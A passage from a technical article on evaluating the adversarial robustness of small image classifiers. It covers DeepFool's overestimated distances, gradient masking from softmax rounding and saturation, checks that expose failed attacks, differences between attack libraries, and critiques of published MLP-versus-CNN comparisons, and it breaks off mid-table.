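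The mean distance of the four correctly classified images is 1.175. Another network with distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 4.1 has the same mean, but its accuracy at a budget of 0.5 is only 20%. One image with an unusually large distance can dominate the mean, so the mean can't replace the accuracies.

Every distance DeepFool measures is an upper limit, because a shorter perturbation that fools the network may exist. If a better attack fools the network on image C at 0.95, accuracy at a budget of 1.0 falls from 40% to 20%. An image on which DeepFool fails has no measured distance, because the perturbation never reached a wrong answer. It should count as correct at every budget, and the number of such failures should be reported with the results.

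Another way to give DeepFool a budget is to shorten any perturbation that exceeds it. *Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (2025) does this in L2 by multiplying the perturbation by $\varepsilon/\|r\|_2$. The resulting accuracy is usually close to the accuracy computed from the distances, since a shortened perturbation tends to stop before the boundary, but it can be lower when the original perturbation went well past the boundary. Unlike PGD, DeepFool does not search within the budget for the most damaging change.

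### Why some images survive

If accuracy after DeepFool is well above zero, the attack has probably failed for technical reasons. A very small overshoot is one possible cause. DeepFool aims at the boundary, where two logits are equal, so rounding errors can change the predicted label there. Single-precision arithmetic stores numbers around 10 in steps of about 0.000001. With ART's default overshoot, the final push past the boundary may change the logits by only a few of these steps.

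Saving the attacked images can cause the same problem even with an overshoot of 0.02. On an image with an L-infinity distance of 0.07, that overshoot adds 0.0014 per pixel. An ordinary image file stores 256 grey levels, which are 0.0039 apart, so rounding can move a pixel by up to 0.002 and bring the image back across the boundary. Measuring labels and distances on the unrounded images avoids this.

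Clipping can also undo the attack. If the earlier classifier with weights $(3,4)$ gives a score of 5 to an image with pixels $(0.5,1)$, DeepFool's step of $(-0.6,-0.8)$ would make the first pixel darker than black. Clipping reduces the change to $(-0.5,-0.8)$, which leaves the score at 0.3 and the label correct. The shortest valid change is $(-0.5,-0.875)$, which moves the second pixel further because the first has reached its limit. A program that clips after every step gradually approaches this solution, but one that clips only at the end leaves the image correctly classified.

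This may affect recurrent networks more than MLPs or CNNs, because DeepFool's L2 step, like that of L2 FGM, can mostly change the blank bottom rows of a digit image. The L-infinity version largely avoids the problem.

### The 2015 comparison of an MLP and LeNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared an MLP with a LeNet-style CNN on MNIST. The MLP had hidden layers of 500 and 150 units, and the CNN had two convolutional layers. They reported the average length of the perturbation relative to the length of the image:

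$$\hat\rho=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\|r_i\|_2}{\|x_i\|_2} .$$

For L-infinity, they replaced both L2 norms with L-infinity norms. They also computed perturbations with FGSM and, in L2 only, with the slower optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues.

| Measurement | MLP | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 1.7% | 1% |
| L2, DeepFool | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| L2, method of Szegedy and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.25 |
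| L2, FGSM | 0.39 | 1.0 |
| L-infinity, DeepFool | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| L-infinity, FGSM | 0.11 | 0.26 |

DeepFool needed perturbations 1.8 times as large in L2 to fool LeNet as to fool the MLP, and 2.5 times as large in L-infinity. LeNet was more robust than the MLP under all three attacks. DeepFool took 50 milliseconds per image on the MLP and 110 on LeNet, while the method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than 2 seconds on the MLP and more than 4 on LeNet.

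The relative distances convert roughly into budgets. The brightest pixel in an MNIST digit is almost always close to 1, so the L-infinity figures are about 0.04 and 0.10 on the usual scale. MNIST's mean and standard deviation imply a typical L2 length of about 9.4, so the relative L2 distances of 0.11 and 0.20 correspond to about 1.0 and 1.9.

The FGSM rows make DeepFool look better than it is. For FGSM, the team used a single $\varepsilon$ for the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, although most images would have needed a smaller one. A fair comparison would have used the smallest successful $\varepsilon$ for each image.

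The paper gives one result per architecture and doesn't report variation between seeds, so it can't show that CNNs in general are more robust than MLPs. A later CNN gives some reason for caution, because its mean DeepFool distance after ordinary training on MNIST was closer to the 2015 MLP's in L2 (1.13) but closer to LeNet's in L-infinity (0.078).

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also warned that an imprecise attack can lead to wrong conclusions. They trained a larger CNN for a few more epochs on small colour photographs perturbed with FGSM, then measured its robustness after each epoch. The FGSM measurements overstated the effect of this training and did not show the loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first extra epoch. More accurate attacks have since exposed similar errors in DeepFool.

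### How much DeepFool overestimates

The later CNN is one of several that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, used to compare DeepFool with FAB, the minimum-distance attack in AutoAttack. FAB uses the same linear approximation but differs in three main ways:

- It finds the nearest point on the approximate boundary that is also a valid image, whereas DeepFool ignores the pixel limits and clips afterwards.
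- It pulls every step towards the original image.
- After finding a misclassified image, it goes a tenth of the way back to the original and continues searching, whereas DeepFool stops.

FAB can also restart from random points. These are the mean distances that the two attacks found for three MNIST CNNs:

| Training and norm | DeepFool | FAB | DeepFool's excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L2 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 13% |
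| Ordinary, L-infinity | 0.078 | 0.066 | 18% |
| On L2 attacks, L2 | 3.10 | 2.24 | 38% |
| On L2 attacks, L-infinity | 0.249 | 0.170 | 46% |
| On L-infinity attacks, L2 | 4.95 | 1.12 | 342% |
| On L-infinity attacks, L-infinity | 0.508 | 0.326 | 56% |

Training on L-infinity attacks made the CNN 4.4 times as robust in L2 as ordinary training did when measured with DeepFool, but only 12% more robust when measured with FAB.

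An excess of 13% or 18% sounds harmless, but it can have a large effect on accuracy, because many images have distances close to the same budget. For the ordinarily trained CNN, Croce and Hein measured these L-infinity accuracies on 1,000 images:

| Budget | DeepFool | FAB, 100 restarts | PGD, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 93.2% | 92.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.05 | 83.4% | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| 0.07 | 61.5% | 42.6% | 40.4% |
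| 0.09 | 33.2% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| 0.11 | 13.1% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

At perturbation budgets of 0.07 and 0.09, accuracy under DeepFool is more than 20 percentage points higher than under PGD, a larger gap than many reported differences between architectures. PGD did slightly better than FAB here, but it needed a separate run for each budget. With 100 restarts each, the five PGD runs took 3,825 seconds and the single FAB run took 1,613.

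FAB's advantage can be much larger when a network has very large logits. Croce and Hein attacked a published defence for colour images at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 90.2% accuracy. Dividing the logits by a million brought that down to 12.9%, and a larger step brought it to 2.5%. FAB left 0.3% without either adjustment.

*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* confirms DeepFool's errors with a very different attack. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear inside each one, so the attack can compute the shortest valid perturbation within a region by solving a standard optimisation problem. There are too many regions to check them all, so it samples regions near the best adversarial example found so far. On MNIST it checked up to 500 regions from each of five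 starting points.

At an L2 budget of 2, the CNN trained on L-infinity attacks kept 91.8% accuracy under DeepFool and 3.2% under this attack. At a budget of 1, the ordinarily trained CNN kept 58.6% and 47.4%, respectively. Across three MNIST networks and five budgets, accuracy under DeepFool averaged 31 points higher than under the best attack tested.

An earlier version of the region-based attack worked only on small MLPs, where its perturbations were up to 9% shorter than those of DeepFool and another established attack. DeepFool's error may therefore be smaller on MLPs than on CNNs, but the experiments differed too much to be sure. The region-based attack can't measure the error on tanh recurrent networks or LSTMs, because it requires a network made of linear pieces. If DeepFool's error differs between families, its distances can rank them wrongly even when every family has ordinary training.

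### Repairs and replacements

Abdollahpourrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *Revisiting DeepFool*, traced the excess length to two causes. The shortest perturbation ends exactly on the boundary and meets it at a right angle, but DeepFool's often does neither. On a CNN for small colour photographs, the team could usually shorten perturbations by several per cent and still fool the network. The success rate dropped sharply only at about 90% of the original length.

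The angle between the perturbation and the direction perpendicular to the boundary depended heavily on the network. Its average cosine was 0.89 for a LeNet (about 27 degrees) and 0.14 for the much larger ResNet-18 (about 82 degrees). This is mildly reassuring for comparisons of small networks, but the test included no MLPs or recurrent networks.

Their remedy, SuperDeepFool, runs DeepFool until the label changes, then keeps only the part of the perturbation that is perpendicular to the boundary at that point. It repeats both steps until this part alone also changes the label. On colour photographs, this reduced the mean L2 distance from 0.17 to 0.11 and raised the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32.

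Other current attacks adjust a budget while they run. DDN takes gradient steps in L2, shrinking the budget after each success and enlarging it after each failure, by 5% each time in Foolbox. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends this idea to other norms. ALMA instead combines the distance and the misclassification requirement in one objective, using the augmented Lagrangian method.

Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues compared these attacks on an MNIST network trained for robustness:

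| Attack | Images fooled | Median L2 distance | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 100% | 1.26 | 1,000 |
| FMN | 89.08% | 1.34 | 1,000 |
| SuperDeepFool | 100% | 1.37 | 52 |
| DDN | 99.27% | 1.97 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 99.98% | 3.34 | 10,000 |

FAB was far more accurate than DeepFool in the earlier tests, yet here its median is 2.7 times ALMA's, so no single attack is a safe standard for every network. The medians should also be read with the success rates. When the team cut DDN from 1,000 iterations to 100, its median fell from 1.97 to 1.46, but it fooled the network on only 94.34% of the images. The median probably leaves out the images where the attack failed, which tend to have the longest distances, so a lower median doesn't necessarily mean a better attack.

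The distance DeepFool finds can depend on the software as well as the algorithm. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks on colour images and found that implementation problems kept many of them from finding better solutions, or from running at all. A reported DeepFool distance is therefore hard to interpret without the name and version of the library.

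Scionis and colleagues run several attacks on each image and keep the smallest successful perturbation. Their pool includes FMN, DDN, ALMA and a new minimum-distance version of Auto-PGD, but neither DeepFool nor FAB. With 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, their selected combinations came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known distances on 12 of 13 test networks in L2 and 10 of 13 in L-infinity. All of these networks classified colour images, so the results may not carry over to MNIST. The new Auto-PGD version still uses DeepFool's basic formula, a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, to set its first perturbation budget.

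An experimenter who already has DeepFool and PGD results can combine them in the same way. If PGD fools the network on an image at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the distance for that image is at most 0.1, even if DeepFool's estimate was 0.14. Using the shorter distance for each image requires no extra gradient computations and can only bring the estimated accuracies closer to the true ones.

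## Checking that high accuracy is not a failed attack

When a network keeps 90% accuracy under PGD, either few adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget or the attack failed to find them. A common reason for this failure is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients are not useful for finding them. MLPs, CNNs and recurrent networks differ in their activation functions and in the number of operations between the pixels and the loss, so masking may inflate the measured robustness of only one family, which can distort the comparison.

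Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found how common the problem was among defended networks. Of nine published defences that claimed to withstand white-box attacks, seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning masking that follows from a defence's design. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They described three mechanisms:

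- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical instability.
- Stochastic gradients vary because the defence adds randomness.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when the output of one computation feeds the next many times over, much as in a recurrent network that reads 28 rows.

Undefended networks can also mask their gradients. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell blank from filled bubbles in 40-by-50-pixel images from scanned ballots. Their three CNNs, the smallest with about 29,000 parameters, kept some accuracy even when the attacker could change the image without limit. The team traced this to numerical instability that turned gradients into zeros, and fixed it by computing the loss from the logits. This task is easier than reading digits, so the effect may be weaker on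 MNIST.

### A softmax that rounds to certainty

The cross-entropy gradient at each logit, $p_k-y_k$, is tiny when the network is confident and right, and rounding can erase it. The table shows this for three classes, of which the first is correct, in single precision (32-bit numbers, the usual format):

| Logits | Exact gradient | Computed gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (4, −4, −4) | (−0.00067, 0.00034, 0.00034) | the same |
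| (9, −9, −9) | (−3.0, 1.5, 1.5) × 10⁻⁸ | (0, 1.5, 1.5) × 10⁻⁸ |
| (60, −60, −60) | (−15, 7.7, 7.7) × 10⁻⁵³ | (0, 0, 0) |

The logits in the middle row come from *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026). To normalise the probabilities, the program adds $3.0\times10^{-8}$ to 1. Single precision has no number that close to 1, so the sum rounds to 1, the correct class gets a probability of exactly 1, and its gradient is zero.

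This happens once the correct logit exceeds the others (strictly, the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials) by about 16.6. The limit is 36.7 in double precision and only 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, where any confidence above about 99.6% rounds to 1. The entries for the wrong classes stay nonzero until the gap reaches about 88, then become zero too. The gradient is then zero at every pixel, so FGM changes nothing and PGD stays at its random starting point.

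The partial failure in the middle row can send the attack the wrong way. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the correct logit at a rate of 3 and each wrong logit at a rate of 1. Brightening makes the network more confident, so the attacker should darken the pixel. In units of $10^{-8}$, the exact and computed pixel gradients are

$$3\times(-3.0)+1.5+1.5=-6.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3\times0+1.5+1.5=3.0 .$$

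FGSM uses only the sign, so with the computed gradient it brightens the pixel by the full budget.

Training settings affect how large the gap gets. In small transformers learning modular addition, Barron and colleagues found that the gap levelled off near 18 with weight decay and a common optimiser setting, and kept growing without weight decay. If image classifiers behave similarly, longer training or less weight decay could make a network look more robust only because its softmax rounds.

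Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, also blames rounding and underflow for overestimates of robustness. Yu rescales the loss to reduce these errors, and the rescaled loss outperformed both cross-entropy and the DLR loss in tests that included MNIST. By contrast, *CE-based white-box adversarial attacks will not work using super-fitting* (2022) presents the vanished gradient as a defence. Its argument covers only attacks that use cross-entropy, so an attack on the logits does not have the same vanishing-gradient problem.

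### Flat units and long chains

Gradients can also vanish inside the network. In single precision, a sigmoid unit outputs exactly 1 once its input passes about 17, and a tanh unit does so at about 9. The computed slope is then zero, so no gradient passes back through that unit. Changing the loss doesn't help, because its gradient would still have to pass through the same units to reach the pixels.

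In a plain recurrent network, much milder saturation may be enough to reduce the gradient to zero. The gradient for the top row is multiplied by 27 factors, and single precision has no ordinary numbers below about $10^{-38}$. The top row's gradient therefore reaches zero if each factor shrinks it to less than about 4% of its previous size. A tanh unit with an input of 2.5 has a slope of 0.027, so a network whose state units all had inputs of that size would lose the gradient unless its recurrent weights made up for the shrinkage.

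Very small gradients harm L2 attacks before they harm FGSM. An L2 step divides the gradient by its length, and computing that length requires squaring the gradient's entries. In single precision, the square of a number far below $10^{-19}$ rounds to zero. If all the entries are that small, the computed length is zero and the L2 step fails, while FGSM can still use their signs.

A ReLU unit can mislead the attacker when it is off for the original image but would switch on after a larger change, because it passes back no gradient even though it can affect the prediction. The first-layer filters of the 2017 MNIST network that ignored pixel values below about 0.3 are an example. A dead unit, which stays inactive on every possible image, also passes back no gradient, but it does not mislead the attacker because it never affects the prediction.

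### The 2017 dispute over saturated networks

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, saturated their networks on purpose. They took the idea from the branches of biological neurons, which can respond more like switches than like weighted sums. Their training penalty pushed each hidden unit towards the flat part of its activation function. On MNIST, with an FGSM budget of 0.25, the accuracies were:

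| Training | Sigmoid MLP | ReLU MLP | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0.41% | 5.62% |
| On FGSM images | 81.71% | 91.04% | 83.83% |
| With the saturation penalty | 94.43% | 94.59% | 98.45% |

The saturated networks outperformed networks trained on attacked images, even though their own training included none. They also resisted iterative attacks. In some cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, the attack failed even after 30 million steps.

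That last result should have raised suspicion. The attack had no limit on perturbation size, so a successful perturbation existed, such as replacing the 3 with a real 7. The image kept changing, but this did not show that the attack was working. The optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients by their recent size, so it can take sizeable steps even when the gradients are mostly rounding error.

A few weeks later, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained their own saturated MLPs and examined the gradients. In the saturated sigmoid MLP, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than normal. The ordinary version had no zero entries. For 97.9% of the images, every entry in the saturated network's gradient was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged.

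To fix this, they computed the gradient on a copy of the network with less steep sigmoids, which barely changed the activations, and gave the resulting image to the original network. In the ReLU MLP, the softmax had saturated, so they scaled down the output layer instead.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under FGSM with repaired gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid MLP, ordinary | 98% | 2.5% | not needed |
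| Sigmoid MLP, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU MLP, ordinary | 98.7% | 0.2% | not needed |
| ReLU MLP, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the same attack would break the original networks, and they did not test the CNN. Their explanation is convincing for the MLPs, because one change to how the attacker computes the gradient removed nearly all of the robustness. The ordinary sigmoid MLP is also useful for comparing classifier families. Its gradients had no zero entries, so sigmoid units don't necessarily mask gradients after normal training.

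### Five checks, in order

A useful first step is to count the images whose gradient is zero at every pixel. This takes one gradient per image and would have revealed the saturated MLPs immediately. Zeros at scattered pixels are harmless, since a CNN can have them over black background. The five checks below largely follow the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed.

1. Compare PGD with FGM at the same norm and budget. PGD with suitable step settings should leave accuracy no higher than FGM does, give or take a few images. If FGM does clearly more damage, PGD's steps are probably too short for the budget, or the search is stuck at a local peak.

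2. Raise the budget until accuracy is close to zero. An L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, to which the network can give only one label. True robust accuracy at 0.5 therefore cannot exceed the share of the largest class, which is 10% on Fashion-MNIST and about 11% on MNIST. A network that seems to keep 40% there proves that the attack has failed. FGM can fail this test merely by overshooting, so PGD is the attack to use.

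3. Double the number of steps and add restarts. The result should hardly change. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) describes a sensible stopping rule, which is to keep doubling the steps until accuracy under attack stops falling. If accuracy keeps falling, the earlier figure came from an unfinished attack. A stable figure is weaker evidence, because an attack with zero gradients is perfectly stable too.

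4. Try an attack on the logits and one without gradients. The simplest logit loss is $\max_{k\ne y}z_k-z_y$, whose gradient has entries of 1 and −1 however confident the network is. If it does much better than cross-entropy, the softmax is probably rounding. If the gradient-free Square Attack beats both, the block is more likely to lie in the hidden units. Random noise is a cruder version of this test. Even 100,000 random points inside the budget should not reveal an adversarial example where the gradient attack found none.

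5. Test each network on adversarial examples made for the others. A white-box attacker knows more, so borrowed examples should do less damage. Goodfellow reads the opposite pattern as evidence of masking. Suppose an LSTM keeps 60% under its own PGD attack but only 35% on images made to fool the CNN. Its robust accuracy is then at most 35%. A study of three families already has all these images, so the check requires no new gradients.

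*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* reports the accuracy of two MNIST CNNs on 500 images under L2 attacks, including the region-based attack that also revealed DeepFool's errors. These results show what the third and fourth checks can uncover.

| Training and budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Region-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
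| Ordinary, 1.0 | 50.8% | 47.2% | 47.4% |
| Ordinary, 2.0 | 10.6% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| On L-infinity attacks, 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 3.2% |
| On L-infinity attacks, 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 0.4% |

Extra starts revealed a problem with the second CNN's result but left its measured accuracy far too high. The error was much smaller for the ordinary CNN, though a single start at a budget of 2.0 still missed adversarial examples for about 50 of the 500 images.

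A network can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the checks as sufficient. They are mainly concerned with defences that add random noise. Athalye and colleagues had themselves cautioned that the checks might miss some kinds of masking.

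### What the path of an attack can reveal

Another way to inspect an attack is to record what happens at every step. Durgule did this for 20-step PGD on three copies of the small Fashion-MNIST CNN, one with ordinary training and two trained on PGD images. Each path began at a single random point, and the study followed 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The accuracies come from a separate test with three restarts:

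| Training | Clean | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| On PGD images, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| On PGD images, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule recorded the loss, the alignment between successive gradients (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) and the step at which the predicted label first became wrong. The ordinary network mostly failed after the first step. The two trained networks had similar loss curves, with final averages of 0.388 and 0.440, although their accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differed by 60 percentage points. Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness and that the step of failure distinguishes the networks much better.

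The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the published loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1. At that budget the two networks' accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar curves. The steps at which images fail cannot differ much either, because about 85% and 89% of the images that each network originally got right were still classified correctly after the whole attack.

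Gradient alignment at the first step averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, which was far more robust at the larger budget. Alignment alone therefore can't show whether a network is robust or is masking its gradients. Low alignment does make the attacker's search harder, however, and the study included no gradient-free attack to confirm the 68.24% accuracy.

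Durgule warns against reading a smooth path as resistance, and recommends using these measurements alongside accuracy under a strong attack. The study covers one architecture and one dataset. The loss curves of the surviving images are probably the most helpful for detecting a failed attack. A loss that rises and then levels off suggests that the attack had enough steps, while one that stays at exactly zero suggests rounding.

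### The same attack in different libraries

Sometimes the network's gradients are fine and the attack code is at fault. *AttackBench* gave every implementation at most 2,000 passes through the network, forward and backward combined, and otherwise kept its default settings. The score is 100 if an attack matches the best result of all the attacks combined at every budget. These are scores on an undefended CNN for colour images:

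| Attack and norm | Adversarial Library | Foolbox | TorchAttacks | DeepRobust | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L-infinity | n/a | 56.2 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| PGD, L-infinity | 96.9 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 86.0 | 77.4 |
| PGD, L2 | 78.5 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 51.4 | 96.1 |
| DeepFool, L2 | n/a | 67.2 | n/a | n/a | 47.9 |

FGSM has almost nothing to configure, and its results agree across all the libraries. PGD results differ by up to 45 points between libraries, and no library is reliably best, since ART's version is the weakest in L-infinity and the strongest in L2. ART's DeepFool used all the passes it was allowed and fooled the network on 78.1% of the images, whereas Foolbox's fooled it on all of them with about 160 passes.

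The most quoted gap between implementations is for Auto-PGD in L1, which scored 90.9 in its original version and about 26 in ART, averaged over five networks. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Evaluating the Evaluators* when urging users to audit attack code before relying on it. The gap is less alarming than it looks because ART runs five random starts by default and the original runs one, so with a fixed number of passes, ART had fewer left to search for smaller perturbations. At a single perturbation budget with no limit on passes, the extra starts would help.

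Other gaps between implementations matter more for measuring accuracy. On larger photographs, the original Auto-PGD scored 39.1 in L-infinity and the Adversarial Library's version scored 97. The original used cross-entropy and the library's version used the DLR loss. This is consistent with rounding in the softmax, though *AttackBench* does not establish that as the cause. When TorchAttacks ran Auto-PGD on batches of images, it made one forward pass, computed no gradients and reported a success rate of 5.2%. It can't have attacked anything, so the 5.2% must be images that the network already mislabelled. The same code was among the best when run on one image at a time.

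That failed run scored 66, ten points more than FGSM, although a failed attack should score about zero by the benchmark's definition. The scores are therefore meaningful only alongside the success rates. The benchmark also saves the best image an attack finds, whereas many libraries return the last one, so users of those libraries may get weaker results than the table suggests.

### Symptoms and remedies

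| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| FGM does more damage than PGD | PGD's steps are too short, or the search is stuck | Scale the step to the budget, add steps and restarts |
| Accuracy well above 11% at L-infinity 0.5 | Zero gradients or faulty code | Count the zero gradients, then try a second library |
| Accuracy keeps falling as steps or restarts increase | The attack had not finished | Keep doubling until the figure is stable |
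| A logit loss beats cross-entropy | The softmax rounds to certainty | Use the logit loss, or double precision for moderate logit gaps |
| Square Attack beats every gradient attack | Saturated or inactive hidden units | Compute gradients on a less steep copy, and count Square Attack's successes |
| Examples from another network beat white-box ones | Masking in the network under test | Count those images as misclassified, then look for the cause |
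| FGSM works but the L2 attack does nothing | Squared gradients round to zero | Divide the gradient by its largest entry before computing its length |
| The error rate under attack equals the clean error rate | The code never changed the images | Measure the perturbation, and try one image at a time |

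## Measured results: fully connected against convolutional networks

Published comparisons of MLPs and CNNs on small greyscale images disagree about which is more robust, and two of them contain figures that cannot be right. The more careful experiments suggest that the disagreement arises partly because "CNN" covers designs that respond quite differently to attacks.

### Five networks and a negative accuracy

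In 2025, Zarras and colleagues published a comparison of five networks in PeerJ Computer Science: an MLP, a LeNet, a small network called Simple CNN, and two larger CNNs, MobileNetV2 and VGG11. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the colour images of CIFAR-10. They attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the size of the perturbation together with a term that rewards misclassification. They ran each attack five times on each network.

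These are three of the losses they report on MNIST:

| Network | Attack | Accuracy lost | Most that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | FGSM | 68 points | 32% |
| MLP | PGD | 33 points | 67% |
| Simple CNN | FGSM | 84 points | 16% |

The last column is calculated as if the score before the attack were perfect, so the real figures are lower. In Zarras and colleagues' results, FGSM lowered Simple CNN's score by 16 points more than the MLP's, although they write that the attack affected the MLP more.

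The PGD row is a bigger problem because PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM at the same norm and budget, and here it did less than half as much. At least 35% of the test images must have fooled the MLP under FGSM but not under PGD. PGD may have had a smaller budget, which would make the two rows incomparable. If the budgets were equal, PGD's steps were probably too short or its search got stuck. The MLP's accuracy under PGD is then far too high, because its robust accuracy is at most 32%.

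LeNet's reported loss of 93 points from a starting accuracy of 91% is impossible, because it would leave an accuracy of −2%. If the 93 is a percentage of the starting accuracy, LeNet's remaining accuracy was 6.4%. If it is a misprint, or the two numbers come from different runs, the remaining accuracy is unknown.

The five runs don't help with any of this because they repeat only the attack, not the training. The networks also can't be ranked by their accuracy after DeepFool.

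The MLP and Simple CNN each lost more than two thirds of their accuracy to a single gradient step, so ordinary training left both highly vulnerable. If their clean accuracies were similar, this MLP also withstood FGSM better than this CNN did. The comparison covers only two trained networks and one weak attack, so it can't show that MLPs are more robust than CNNs.

The results do not establish that simpler networks are more robust. In the reviews that PeerJ published with the article, one reviewer singled out as valuable the observation that simple models such as LeNet sometimes resist attacks better than VGG11 and MobileNetV2. However, LeNet's figures are unreliable, and VGG11 took images of 224 by 224 pixels. Enlarging an image can make the same L-infinity budget more damaging, whatever the network's complexity.

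The same reviewer thought the five runs made the results more credible. Another called the statistical evaluation superficial, and a third asked for the attack hyperparameters. No reviewer mentioned the negative accuracy or the weak PGD results in the published comments.

### An MLP that reads pure noise

Shree, Mathew and Chowdhary (2022) make the most striking claim for MLPs in *A study on the deviations in performance of FNNs and CNNs*. They trained MLPs with one or two hidden layers on MNIST, and CNNs with three, four, six or eight convolutional layers. The CNNs used 3 by 3 filters, with max pooling after every second convolution. They tested only FGSM attacks, at budgets from 0.1 to 16. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent.

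| Budget | MLP, 32 units | MLP, 256 units | MLP, 256 and 32 units | CNN, 3 convolutions | CNN, 8 convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 96.20 | 97.70 | 99.47 | 99.45 |
| 0.1 | 39.11 | 88.69 | 94.02 | 94.50 | 96.47 |
| 0.3 | 25.21 | 87.03 | 87.66 | 37.50 | 79.11 |
| 0.5 | 23.44 | 88.97 | 91.35 | 14.50 | 65.15 |
| 1 | 18.80 | 88.61 | 89.47 | 16.39 | 40.38 |
| 2 | 19.99 | 88.08 | 90.66 | 19.56 | 30.04 |
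| 16 | 21.23 | 86.20 | 91.74 | 19.17 | 16.73 |

No network can have a robust accuracy above about 11% on MNIST at an L-infinity budget of 0.5. Yet Shree and colleagues report around 90% for the two wider MLPs at that budget, with little change as it grows to 16, and conclude that MLPs are much more robust than CNNs. They acknowledge that the images are sheer noise to a person by a budget of 1, and they leave it to future work to explain how an MLP can still classify them.

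The most likely explanation is that the attack on the MLPs failed. Nayebi and Ganguli's ordinary ReLU MLP kept only 0.41% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.25. The MLPs' accuracy at a budget of 0.1 also rose from 39% to 89% when the number of hidden units increased from 32 to 256, a suspiciously large benefit from width alone. Faulty gradients could produce such results, as could testing the MLPs on images made to fool another network. A PGD run or a count of zero gradients would have helped to find the cause.

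The results at the largest budgets are also inconsistent. If the attack clips pixels to between 0 and 1, a budget of 1 already turns every pixel with a nonzero gradient fully black or white. Budgets of 2 and 16 then produce the same image as a budget of 1, so a fixed network must give it the same label. Yet the accuracy of the CNN with eight convolutions falls from 40.38% to 16.73% between budgets of 1 and 16. Either the networks received unclipped images, or the tests at different budgets used different images or networks.

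The CNN results at small budgets are more believable, and they are still valid upper bounds on robust accuracy if the attack stayed within its budget. The CNN with three convolutions, for example, has a robust accuracy of at most 37.5% at a budget of 0.3. The apparent advantage of eight convolutions is much less certain. The eight-convolution network's 65.15% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 is also far above the 11% ceiling, so FGSM missed most of the adversarial examples for that network. FGSM's single step can overshoot them, and may do so more often in a deeper network with a more curved loss.

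### Comparing distances

Measuring the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's prediction avoids having to choose a perturbation budget. In the 2015 DeepFool experiment, LeNet needed perturbations 1.8 times as large as the MLP's in L2 norm. By contrast, Tabacof and Valle (2015) write in the abstract of *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* that a shallow classifier seems more robust than a deep CNN, though in their conclusion they say only that it seems no more susceptible.

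Tabacof and Valle used logistic regression, not an MLP, as their shallow classifier. It computes a single weighted sum of the pixels for each class, and it mislabelled about 7.5% of the MNIST test images. The CNN, with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 256 units, mislabelled 0.8%. For each classifier, they took 125 correctly labelled digits, picked a random wrong label for each, and searched for the smallest distortion that produced that label.

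They then added random noise to the attacked images, scaled to the size of each distortion, and recorded the new labels. A little noise returned more of the logistic regression's adversarial images to the correct class than of the CNN's, but with a lot of noise, more of the logistic regression's images stayed adversarial. This test measures how stable the wrong labels are under noise, not how much distortion the attack needed.

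The distortions themselves favour the CNN. These are their averages in grey levels from 0 to 255:

| Classifier | Mean of the distortion | Standard deviation across pixels |
|---|---|---|
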